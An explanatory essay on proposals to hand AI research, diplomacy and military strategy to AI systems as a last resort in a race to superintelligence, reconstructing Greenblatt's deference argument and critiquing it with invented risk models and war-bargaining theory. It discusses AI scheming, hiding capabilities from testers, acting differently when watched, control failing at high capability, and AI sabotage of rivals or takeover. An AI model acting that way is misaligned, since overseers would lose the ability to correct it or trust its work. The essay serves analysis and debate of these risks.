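# Delegating AI research, diplomacy and military strategy to AI systems as a last resort in a race to superintelligence

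## What would be handed over, and why a race raises the question

Emergency delegation to AI is a proposal for what a company or government should do if it is racing a rival to superintelligence and runs out of time. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Under the proposal, the company or government would hand AI systems the research that makes AI safer and more capable, and perhaps also the related diplomacy and military planning, because people would be too slow or not good enough. The proposal's defenders mostly regard it as a last resort.

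Suppose a project is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Its newest AI systems design experiments and anticipate the rival's moves better than the project's own researchers and strategists do, and they work many times faster. The project's leaders could require a person to approve every experiment and every message to a foreign government, but they would lose most of the speed advantage. They could stop and study the systems until they understood them, but that would use up the four-month lead. Or they could tell the systems what they want and let them act without approval for each step.

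The case is hypothetical, but AI companies already delegate some research work to AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments inside the companies that build them. People at those companies still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### The terms

A project's lead time is the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it can spend on safety without being overtaken. Much of that time would go to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its overseers intend. The failure of alignment that matters most here is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Apollo Research, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), notes that a scheming system might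 hide its abilities as well as its goals from its testers. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it appears to be.

An AI system is corrigible if it is willing to let the people in charge correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Corrigibility is less demanding than perfect alignment, since people may still be able to repair a corrigible system whose aims are somewhat mistaken. Much of the case for emergency delegation relies on this possibility of repair.

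A few months could matter so much because AI progress could become very fast once AI systems do the research that improves AI. This is called an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

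Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on what the paper calls the returns to research effort, written *r*, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps a steady pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, at which point a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take roughly five weeks.

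Those conditions are very uncertain. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. In the paper's judgement, productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

If AI research moved at ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as forty months do now, and a safety committee that met weekly would have ten weeks' worth of developments to review each time. The lead would be worth far more than it is today, but the people supervising the research and trying to use the lead well would work no faster.

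### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting AI systems do a kind of work or make a kind of decision, and it comes in degrees. Engineers have graded these degrees for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machinery. For today's AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very able agent can be built so that it must ask before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the level of autonomy an organisation allows to the accountability it is willing to assume. For the project with the four-month lead, its systems'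 skill at planning a negotiation therefore does not settle whether they should conduct one.

These scales mostly measure how much a person takes part. The argument over emergency delegation depends more on whether people could stop the system if it were working against them. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that only runs calculations in the background, all day, without supervision. It has a great deal of autonomy but little power over its owner. By contrast, a minister might personally sign every clause of a treaty drafted by an AI and still have to trust the AI, because the minister couldn't tell a sound clause from a deliberately harmful one.

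Researchers call that kind of reliance deference, meaning that people delegate to an AI, trust its judgement and could not stop it if it were working against them. This usage follows Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* Deference is partial when it covers only some tasks and full when it covers nearly all. A handover goes further, giving AI lasting authority over society's direction. The invented examples below show what each degree would look like in practice.

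| Degree | AI research | Diplomacy | Military planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI suggests experiments; scientists choose and run them | AI analyses a rival's statements for a negotiator | AI sets out options for a staff officer |
| Supervised tasks | AI writes code and runs experiments; people review the results and can undo them | AI drafts proposals; officials check and approve each one before it goes out | AI prepares a supply plan; commanders check it before using it |
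| Partial deference | AI judges whether a new model is safe, and nobody can check the judgement; people still set strategy | AI negotiates technical inspections by itself; ministers decide whether to sign | AI runs the defence of military networks too fast for anyone to intervene; people decide on the use of force |
| Full deference | AI builds its own successors and decides when to make them more capable | AI chooses the negotiating strategy and makes commitments | AI sets strategy and directs operations |
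| Handover | AI decides permanently what later AI systems are for | AI settles relations between states, with no date for returning the power | AI holds lasting command of the armed forces |

Projects tend to move from supervising AI systems to partly deferring to them when tasks are hard to check, meaning that people cannot reliably judge the quality of the work even after seeing the result. A decision to spend this month on safety and next month on capability, for example, may look equally reasonable whether it was wise or disastrous, and no one can repeat the year to test the alternative. Greenblatt expects projects to defer on particular tasks well before they defer on everything. People might keep control of strategy until later systems are good enough to be trusted with it.

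Full deference in his sense means handing over virtually all of the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, along with the strategic decisions. It also includes handling risks from outside the project, such as rival AI projects, hostile states and terrorists. This involves diplomacy and military planning, because a project cannot hold off a foreign rival by improving its own software alone.

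Even so, Greenblatt does not intend a handover. He wants people to keep making the long-run decisions about values, such as how the Earth should be governed, and he wants the AI systems to stay corrigible to a group of people or an institution that people run. But full deference begins when people could no longer stop a hostile system, so they keep the final say only if the system yields to them. They can take the work back after the emergency if the system is corrigible, but if it is scheming, they will have handed over control without meaning to and may not find out until they try to reverse it.

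### What "last resort" means

The claim is that AI systems should take over this work in an emergency because delegation is the least bad choice left if the race cannot be stopped, too little time remains to make the systems trustworthy first, and people can no longer keep up. Greenblatt similarly thinks full deference is probably the best available strategy for a project that is badly rushed and cannot gain more time, and he would use systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. He also writes that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that having more time would be much better.

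Critics reject this claim for different reasons, which they sometimes conflate. Those who believe that governments can halt the race, or who expect AI progress to stay slow enough for people to supervise, need not dispute the conditional, because they think its conditions will never hold. Others disagree more deeply. They grant every condition and still oppose delegation, because they think an AI that nobody can stop is worse than a rival who reaches superintelligence first.

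Another difficulty is that the people who might one day invoke the conditions are, in many cases, the people running the race. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended what he calls "plan C". As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies accelerate, build very powerful and dangerous AI with as much lead time as they can get, use that lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this is functionally the same as an openly domineering plan to win, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and so should get there first.

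Plan C is advice about how to compete in the race, whereas the last-resort claim is about what to do once the race has gone badly. But a company that follows plan C puts pressure on its rivals, and so helps create the shortage of time that would later justify delegation. Even if such an emergency is real, outsiders have reason to ask, well beforehand, what the company has done to avoid it.

### The race in December 2026

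A race here means competition between states or companies in which each fears that slowing down would let a rival reach superintelligence first. Two such races now overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the leading developers, are competing with one another, and all three are American companies competing with Chinese developers who trail them.

The Chinese developers are some months behind. The AI Security Institute tested two of their models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The comparison covers only one kind of skill and only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is also based on release dates, and companies use their systems internally before releasing them, so the real lead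 could be longer. Subject to these limits, the four months in the invented case are at the low end of the measured range.

A gap of that size is frightening because it might suddenly widen. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresaw this might threaten or take preemptive action. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict.

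Some specialists in international security doubt that the prize is so large. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not give a state a reliable way to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. The opponent could use decoys, disperse its weapons or find other ways to deliver them, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected its rival to gain such a power might still attack. By Mueller's reasoning, the race could produce the emergency in which someone resorts to delegation even if Fearon is right about the technology.

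Governments have started to talk about this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements issued after the talks. The agreement Bessent described, if it holds, would seem to exclude full deference in military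 planning, though a rule that people be "involved" could permit a good deal of partial deference.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of several AI companies also called for restraint in September 2026. They proposed pacing the development of the most advanced systems, with outside evaluators inside the companies as a first step. Neither effort has yet shown whether the race can be stopped, and delegation is proposed only for the case in which it cannot.

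### Who is arguing, and the word "handoverism"

For some years, mainly AI safety researchers and people at the leading AI companies discussed handing control to AI. In the autumn of 2026 the discussion reached a much larger public, largely through a new word, "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, traces the word to the AI safety world and credits its clearest definition to Alexander's October essay *Against Against Handover*. Alexander distinguished handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. He defines handoverists as people who put human interests first and think that well-aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best.

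On November 11, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo published *Handing over humanity* (2026), a critical account of what she had heard since moving to San Francisco three weeks earlier. One person building AI at a large company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. On November 16, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley posted that everyone thinking about AI should learn the word. Parekh recorded 136,000 views of the post. By the end of the month, company leaders were disputing the idea in public.

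Researchers' positions on handover do not closely follow company loyalties. In the roundup *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects the policy writer Dean Ball's suggestion that a "silent consensus" for handover exists. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors. Apollo Research wants governments to find out quickly how much of the research loop companies have already automated. Mowshowitz himself dislikes handover but thinks nobody has a better plan, short of not building superintelligence.

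It is hard to say how many people hold the view, partly because the word covers so much. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. Teslo based this on conversations, and the versions she included range from welcoming the prospect to being resigned to it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the same figure as the share that "supports handover", which is a stronger claim. The man Teslo quoted would count toward her estimate even though he plainly does not support what he expects. The estimate also doesn't show how many people would accept emergency delegation but oppose a permanent handover, which is roughly Greenblatt's position.

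## The argument for letting AI systems run research and strategy when time is short

Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research is mostly about how a project could defer to AI systems in a hurry and still leave people the final say. He says in one sentence that full deference is probably the best option for a badly rushed project, "though I won't argue for this here". But the premises he states, together with a roadmap he wrote with Thomas Larsen, are enough to reconstruct the argument.

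### The premises

One premise is that refusing to defer to AI systems becomes uncompetitive. As the systems improve, a project that keeps decisions for its own staff falls further behind one that doesn't. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow part of a job limits the speed of the whole. If people must do a twentieth of a research programme at their own pace, the programme can go at most twenty times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Greenblatt expects AI systems about as capable as the top human experts to run more than thirty times faster than people. At that speed, the twentieth left to people would take up more than half of the programme's total time.

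Greenblatt also thinks that control fails above some level of capability. In this literature, control means safety measures that would work even if the AI were scheming, such as monitoring its actions, limiting its access and checking its output. He leaves aside arrangements in which weaker, trusted AI systems control a stronger one, because people would then be deferring to the weaker ones.

The remaining premise is that rivals leave little time. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a summary of the plan by Greenblatt and Larsen, assumes that a responsible company is in the lead, that its leaders will make large sacrifices to avoid an AI takeover, and that a competitor will overtake it within one to twelve months.

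Greenblatt and Larsen define the minimum capability at which AI could take over the work and the maximum capability at which it can still be controlled without an excessive burden. They expect the second to be higher, though they are unsure. If they are right, the company would defer to a system that it could still control. The case for deferring at that point would depend almost entirely on the shortage of time, because the company would give up control only to avoid the delay of checking the system's work, and the failure of control at higher capability levels would matter only for later systems.

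### What the AI systems would have to do

The AI systems' central task is to build aligned successors, which partly involves interpreting what instructions mean for more capable AI. An instruction not to manipulate people is clear enough for today's AI, but somebody has to work out what it means for an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Greenblatt would leave much of this interpretation to the AI systems, which could ask people when in doubt.

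The AI systems would also have to handle outside risks. If a competitor's AI were becoming misaligned, they might publish better alignment methods and urge the competitor to use them. If terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon, the AI systems would have to organise a defence, because being ahead of the terrorists would not be enough. Greenblatt thinks that holding off rivals probably requires staying ahead of them in AI, industry and military strength, or slowing them down.

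Greenblatt treats buying time as a task in its own right, and slowing rivals is one way to do it. The AI systems could press for regulation, reach agreements with foreign competitors or sabotage them. They would also have to choose the strategy, dividing their effort among all these tasks and deciding when to build a more capable system. He accepts that this choice could be ugly. An AI might reduce the total risk by building a successor that it could not be confident was aligned, because only that successor could stop a reckless rival in time.

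Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies working in parallel for months, each at perhaps fifty times human speed, so that each does a decade or two of human work. That would be far more than a committee could follow. People would give the copies a broad mandate, roughly to work out how to keep the future under human control and then do it.

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, uses "corrigible" to describe AI systems that accept correction, tell the people in charge the truth, avoid manipulating them, and stop other AI systems, including their own successors, from manipulating or obstructing those people. He thinks an AI that pursued good outcomes directly, without taking orders, would be a substantially worse alternative because it would be riskier and leave fewer options open.

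The roadmap lists four ways such a period could end safely. The leading project could find an alignment method with low enough overhead for every competitor to adopt. It could outpace them all. It could persuade governments to stop them or to require safe methods. Or it could stop them by sabotage, a category in which Greenblatt and Larsen include the company taking over the world. They don't recommend all of these options, but other governments would have good reason to fear a mandate broad enough to cover every one.

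### Why defer to the weakest system that can do the job

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt advises deferring to AI systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy, rather than waiting for the most capable AI that the project can build. He thinks this minimum is around the level of top human experts.

His main reason is that he expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. That claim depends on evidence discussed in "Whether AI systems are capable and honest enough for the work". Weaker systems are also easier to oversee during training, and they do less damage if someone steals them or uses them to seize power. A project that defers early can leave the harder decision of whether to build and trust something smarter to AI systems, which have far more working time to consider it than people do.

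He worries that companies may be biased against deference, because handing strategy to an AI sounds more frightening than training a stronger AI and keeping people nominally in charge. They may therefore keep scaling up while they put off preparing for deference. Greenblatt and Larsen predict that companies will in practice drift into deference, with staff who still hold their titles but can no longer follow what is happening.

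Greenblatt sets a lower bar for the AI's judgement than one might expect. He thinks the judgement of Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, or of Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, would probably be good enough, even though the two disagree enormously. He argues that poor judgement within that range might make the work several times slower but would not usually be fatal. This is plausible for research, where a wrong idea wastes some time and an experiment may expose it, but less plausible for strategy. If Kaplan and Soares ran the same project, they would disagree about whether to build the next system at all, and if one of them is badly wrong about that, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

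Another difficulty is that nobody knows the minimum capability needed. Larsen's tentative 80 percent range for how much AI would be speeding up AI research by then is 5 to 100 times. Greenblatt himself says good strategy may require learning from scarce evidence as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI that could do this, and could train on vastly more material than anyone can read in a lifetime, might become far superhuman within weeks, leaving no modest system to defer to. He guesses that such efficient learning is not required, but says his uncertainty makes deference look substantially less attractive.

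Greenblatt gives less weight to the worry that a modest system would be too slow. He argues that people would need at least a few months to make deference safe, so it hardly matters whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than people. That is true only if fairly little work remains. Work that would take people five years would take the slower AI three months and the faster one about four days, but work that would take people twenty-five years would take the slower AI fifteen months, which is longer than any lead in the roadmap. Greenblatt answers that the first AI systems need not finish the work themselves, because they can build faster successors once they judge it safe. The plan then depends on how well each generation judges and improves the next.

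### The basin and the tax

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt calls the hoped-for condition a "basin of good deference". AI systems are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe on the way. If the basin exists, the AI that people build doesn't have to be perfectly aligned, as long as it is good enough to start in the basin.

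Two lines of AI systems might look almost the same at the start but differ greatly after ten generations, depending on whether each generation reduces or magnifies the flaws it inherits. Using invented numbers, if each generation passes on only 80 percent of its predecessor's flaws, about a tenth of the original flaws remain after ten generations. If each generation's flaws are instead 20 percent larger than the last, they end up about six times as large.

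The idea extends an older one, the basin of corrigibility, in which an AI that accepts correction helps people make it more correctable. Greenblatt thinks good deference requires more than accepting correction, because a perfectly obedient AI with poor judgement could still scale up too fast and build a successor that obeys nobody. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says he doesn't know how it works or how hard it is to reach. If it doesn't exist, he writes, people could defer only on other tasks and would need another way out of the race.

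Staying in the basin takes effort that a reckless rival would spend on capability. Greenblatt uses the term "deference-goodness tax" for the work needed to keep AI safe to defer to at a given level of capability, relative to the work needed to reach that level. The tax could be negligible if researchers have already found methods that keep working as AI improves. It could also exceed 100 percent, and his example is ten times the capability effort.

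The tax uses up a project's lead time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project that ignores safety makes a certain amount of progress in a month. With the same resources, a project with a 100 percent tax needs two months to make that progress, and one with a tenfold tax needs eleven. To avoid being overtaken, they must start with leads of one month and ten months respectively, minus any time their AI systems can gain by slowing the rival. Greenblatt expects the tax to fall eventually because he thinks AI will increase the supply of thinking faster than the supply of computing power, and that safety research benefits more from additional thinking. He does not estimate the total tax.

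He thinks that, given a good start, the AI systems would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" (the question mark is his) of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The condition matters even more than the number, because throughout the essay he mostly assumes that somebody has separately dealt with scheming and with other problems that would make tests misleading, such as enemies tampering with the training data or AI systems behaving differently because they know they are being tested.

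The estimate excludes the risk of scheming. In a footnote, Greenblatt says that for a careful developer with months of lead, the kind of company he is advising, most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming, either by the AI systems it defers to or by earlier ones.

His roadmap with Larsen, which takes scheming into account, is much bleaker. They write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". The two judgements are compatible. If a good start leads to success nine times in ten, and the plan succeeds only half the time, then the chance of a good start is about 56 percent. The 90 percent figure assumes a good start, so quoting it as the odds that emergency deference would work leaves out most of what could go wrong.

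### The argument Greenblatt does not give

The argument for deferring to AI systems when time is short has to show only that the alternatives are worse, not that deference is safe. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog makes a similar argument for "bumpers", a trial-and-error approach in which developers run many independent checks on an AI and fix the problems they find. The essay concedes that this approach largely gives up on confident arguments for safety, but defends it as the best option available if AI keeps advancing as fast as expected.

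For deference, the reconstructed argument runs as follows.

- A catastrophe from outside the project is likely by some date unless somebody does a large amount of safety and defence work first.
- People cannot do enough of that work in time, even with the help of AI whose output they check.
- AI systems that people no longer check could do enough of it.
- No other use of the remaining time offers a better chance.
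- The risk that the AI systems fail or turn on the project is smaller than the risk of catastrophe without them.

If all five claims are true, a project that wants to avoid catastrophe should defer. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say which claim is false or object to deference for a reason other than risk.

The claim that people cannot keep up depends on how much work there is. One commentator who has modelled Greenblatt's argument supposes that a rival is three months from runaway improvement in AI software, and that preparing for it safely would take people 25 to 125 years. The project would then have to work 100 to 500 times faster than people do. The commentator estimates that AI thinks 50 times faster, that growing from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 copies multiplies the speed by another 10 to 20, and that working around the clock multiplies it by 3. Together these factors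 give a speedup of at least 1,500 times, which leaves some room for waste. If people checked everything, even with AI help, they might manage a tenfold speedup.

But the commentator admits that the estimate of 25 to 125 years is not derived from anything. If the necessary work is only ten times what people could do in the time available, supervised AI might be enough and there would be no need to defer. Much of the disagreement about emergency deference may be about how much work is needed. Nobody has measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could before knowing what aligning much smarter AI requires.

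The argument also claims that nothing else offers a better chance. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss several alternatives. A company could keep control of its AI and use it to gain a military advantage, and so gain time. It could also try to copy human minds into computers, so that people could work at machine speed. In their roadmap, Larsen and Greenblatt estimate that this would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives, given an enormous effort, and they consider it almost hopeless with a lead of months. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another alternative, a proposed verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

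The company could also drop out of the race, let competitors overtake it, put everything into safety research, and offer the results to whoever takes the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation" and say it may prove, in hindsight, to have been the obviously right choice. Governments would be more likely to believe a warning of danger from a company that had given up its position. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that competitors would use the research properly, but warn that this doubt is "potentially self serving". They rule the option out mainly because they think chief executives would refuse.

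A company's unwillingness to stop is a weak reason for ruling out stopping. A staff member who cannot persuade the chief executive to stop may reasonably treat stopping as impossible and look for the next best plan. The chief executive can't reason that way, because whether to stop is their own decision. The argument for delegating to AI systems is therefore much stronger as advice to a safety team inside a racing company than as the company's justification to everyone else.

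The last claim, that deferring carries less risk than not deferring, can be put in a formula. Let *g* be the chance that the AI systems are trustworthy and capable enough at the start, *s* the chance that such systems then succeed, and *c* the chance of catastrophe if people keep control. Assume that a bad start always ends in catastrophe. Deferring is then the safer choice when

*g* × *s* > 1 − *c*.

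If *s* is 90 percent, Greenblatt's figure, and keeping control has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the project should defer only if it is at least 89 percent sure of a good start. The required confidence falls to 56 percent if the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, and to 22 percent if that chance is 80 percent. Greenblatt extends this reasoning to an extreme case, writing that with little enough time left, it could make sense to defer "in a hail mary" to AI systems that are probably scheming.

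The worse a project thinks the alternative is, the less it has to trust its AI before deferring to it. *c* is the most dangerous number in the argument because it is the project's own estimate of what its rivals will do. Greenblatt suggests that even a poor chance of success might be better than leaving the job to the next developer, who is very likely to do worse. Every company in the race can tell itself this. If *c* is really 50 percent and frightened executives put it at 80 percent, they will defer to AI systems that they believe have a one in four chance of being good enough. By the formula, this will cut humanity's chance of survival from 50 percent to between 22 and 23 percent, while the executives believe they have improved it.

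The argument for deference also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If a rival would build superintelligence with about the same care, being overtaken may be a serious political loss but adds little to the danger of AI takeover. In that case, a project that treats losing the race as equal to everyone dying overestimates the harm of losing, and will find the argument convincing for that reason.

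Deferring as a last resort is still clearly the better choice for some values of *g*, *s* and *c*, and a project that really faced those values would be wrong to refuse out of squeamishness. But the reconstruction shows that a shortage of time isn't enough by itself to justify deferring. Greenblatt's earlier figures suggest how much better it would be to escape the shortage. According to a summary of his *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent with the strongest institutional support for safety and at 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort.

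### Choosing the moment

A project that has decided to defer to AI systems still has to decide when. Deferring today means relying on systems it has barely tested, while waiting until the last day may give it trustworthy systems that have no time to do anything.

The commentator's model of early deference, or "early handoff", starts with a company with a lead of one to twelve months, good intentions and AI that looks aligned. The company has three ways to try to minimise the sum of two risks: that a rival causes a catastrophe, and that its own AI causes one by scheming.

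The company decides how much of its lead to use for training more capable AI before stopping. More training makes the AI better at strategy but also better at deceiving its testers, and it uses up time. The company then divides the rest of the lead between testing the AI and letting it work. It also decides how closely people check the work. Close checking protects the company against a scheming AI, but it slows an honest one and may lead people to reject good advice that they don't understand.

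In the model, the best plan for a large enough workload is to stop training early, test for a while, and then let the AI work with very little checking. Greenblatt reaches the same recommendation by a different argument. The model also shows that if a company spends too long preparing, its AI may no longer be able to finish in time. The company then trains a stronger AI, but this uses up more of its lead, so it needs an even stronger one. Eventually it would have to trust the most dangerous system it could build, with hardly any testing.

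The commentator gives the direction of each effect but no measurements. An invented example can show how the split of time between testing and working matters. Suppose a project has a six-month lead and spends *t* months of it preparing, and that two things can go wrong.

- The AI systems turn out to be untrustworthy or incompetent. This risk is 40 percent with no preparation and halves with every two months of it.
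- The AI systems are good but have too little time. This risk is 30 percent if no time remains and halves with every month left over.

Adding the two gives a total, in percent, of 40 × 2^(−*t*/2) + 30 × 2^(−(6−*t*)). This slightly overstates the danger because it double-counts the cases in which both things go wrong.

| Months of preparation | Bad start | Too little time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
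| 0 | 40% | 0.5% | about 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | about 22% |
| 4 | 10% | 7.5% | about 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 30% | 35% |

Preparing too little and preparing too long are both risky. The total risk is lowest, at about 17 percent, after roughly 3.6 months of preparation, when another day would remove as much risk as it adds. At that point the risk of a bad start is twice the risk of running out of time, because the first takes twice as long to halve as the second takes to double.

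Now shorten the lead, or lengthen it, and leave everything else the same.

| Lead | Best time to prepare | Time left for the AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.4 months | about 4% |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | about 17% |
| 4 months | 2.3 months | 1.7 months | about 27% |
| 2 months | 0.9 months | 1.1 months | about 43% |

For each month of lead the project loses, the best plan has about twenty fewer days for preparation and ten fewer for the AI. With a lead of less than about eighteen days, the best course is to defer immediately, without preparing. The total risk doubles whenever the lead shrinks by three months. Choosing the right day to defer matters, but at most of these leads an extra three months would reduce the risk more. With a six-month lead, for example, preparing for two or four months instead of 3.6 adds at most five percentage points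 to the risk, whereas losing three months of lead adds seventeen.

Most of the months of preparation would be spent on testing. Greenblatt's plan for Redwood Research is first to rule out scheming as far as possible, then to build tests of judgement on hard problems and improve the AI until it does well on them, while taking care not to teach it merely to pass. He proposes long trial runs, perhaps a fifth as long as the AI would have to work once people defer to it. In the six-month example, a trial would last about two weeks, in which an AI at fifty times human speed could do nearly two years of work. But people might then need months or years to judge whether the work was any good. Greenblatt expects the whole process to be "a huge mess" if a project has to fit it into a few months.

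The example assumes that preparation keeps working, which may be its least realistic feature. Suppose that 15 of the 40 percentage points come from scheming that no available test can find, so preparation reduces only the other 25. The best time to defer then moves from 3.6 months to about 3.2, and the total risk rises from 17 percent to about 28 percent. Undetectable scheming favors deferring sooner because the example assumes that the project will defer in any case, and more testing is a poor use of the lead if it can't reveal the main danger. A project that has not yet committed to deferring should instead reconsider whether to defer at all.

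The calculations also leave out a benefit of waiting. While people still hold control, the rival may stumble, governments may intervene, or researchers may find a better method. The commentator points out that the model treats deferring to a schemer after one month as no worse than doing so after six, although the earlier mistake loses five months in which one of these things might have happened. This favours deferring later than the table suggests, and how much later depends on how likely such events are.

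The company also has to listen to the AI once it has deferred to it. A wise AI might tell its owners that they have been reckless and ought to slow down. Greenblatt fears that companies would train their systems not to say such things, or would order them to go as fast as possible. He imagines leaders who prefer a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 percent chance of AI takeover, to a 20 percent chance of building it with no risk of takeover. Such leaders could follow all of his technical advice and still overrule the AI on whether to slow down, the decision for which they most need its judgement.

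## AI systems as negotiators and treaty enforcers between rival states

Greenblatt would have the AI systems reach agreements with foreign competitors, among other jobs. A good agreement would remove the time pressure that justified deferring to the AI systems. But governments already employ experienced diplomats and still have no treaty that stops the race. Whether AI could do better depends on what usually prevents rivals from agreeing.

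### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

Two states could agree beforehand to the same division of territory or power that a war would produce, and avoid the deaths and destruction of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states so often fail to reach such agreements.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 0.1. On average, fighting gives A 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and B 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so both sides do better under any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war, both sides would accept any share for A from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the states can divide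 the prize, if necessary through payments or concessions on other issues.

Negotiations can fail because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If A believes it would win with probability 0.8, it will accept a share of no less than 0.7. If B puts A's chance at only 0.4, it will concede no more than 0.5, so no division is acceptable to both. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side gains by appearing stronger than it is, which gives the other little reason to believe it.

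Russia's leaders were almost certain in 1904 that they could beat Japan, and they refused repeated Japanese offers over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far their own army had improved. According to Fearon, they could not use this knowledge to get a better offer. Russia would have dismissed a bare claim that Japan was stronger than it looked, and Japan could not explain its war plan convincingly without making the plan less likely to succeed.

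The other obstacle is that states cannot make binding promises. Suppose A is growing stronger, and its chance of winning a war will rise to 0.9 by next year.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| What A can expect from war | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| What B can expect from war | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to war | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1 |

A would willingly promise to leave B 0.4 next year, since keeping 0.6 in peace is better for A than fighting now. But next year A will be able to get 0.8 by fighting, so it will have no reason to settle for 0.6. B can therefore expect at most 0.2 by waiting, compared with 0.3 by fighting now, so it attacks even though both sides fully understand the situation. B may do this without fearing an invasion, because, as Fearon points out, a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later.

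With these costs, B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 0.2, the combined cost of war to the two sides. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down in several kinds of conflict. An intelligence explosion could produce such a shift, and a government that fell a few months behind might expect to lose most of its bargaining power within the year.

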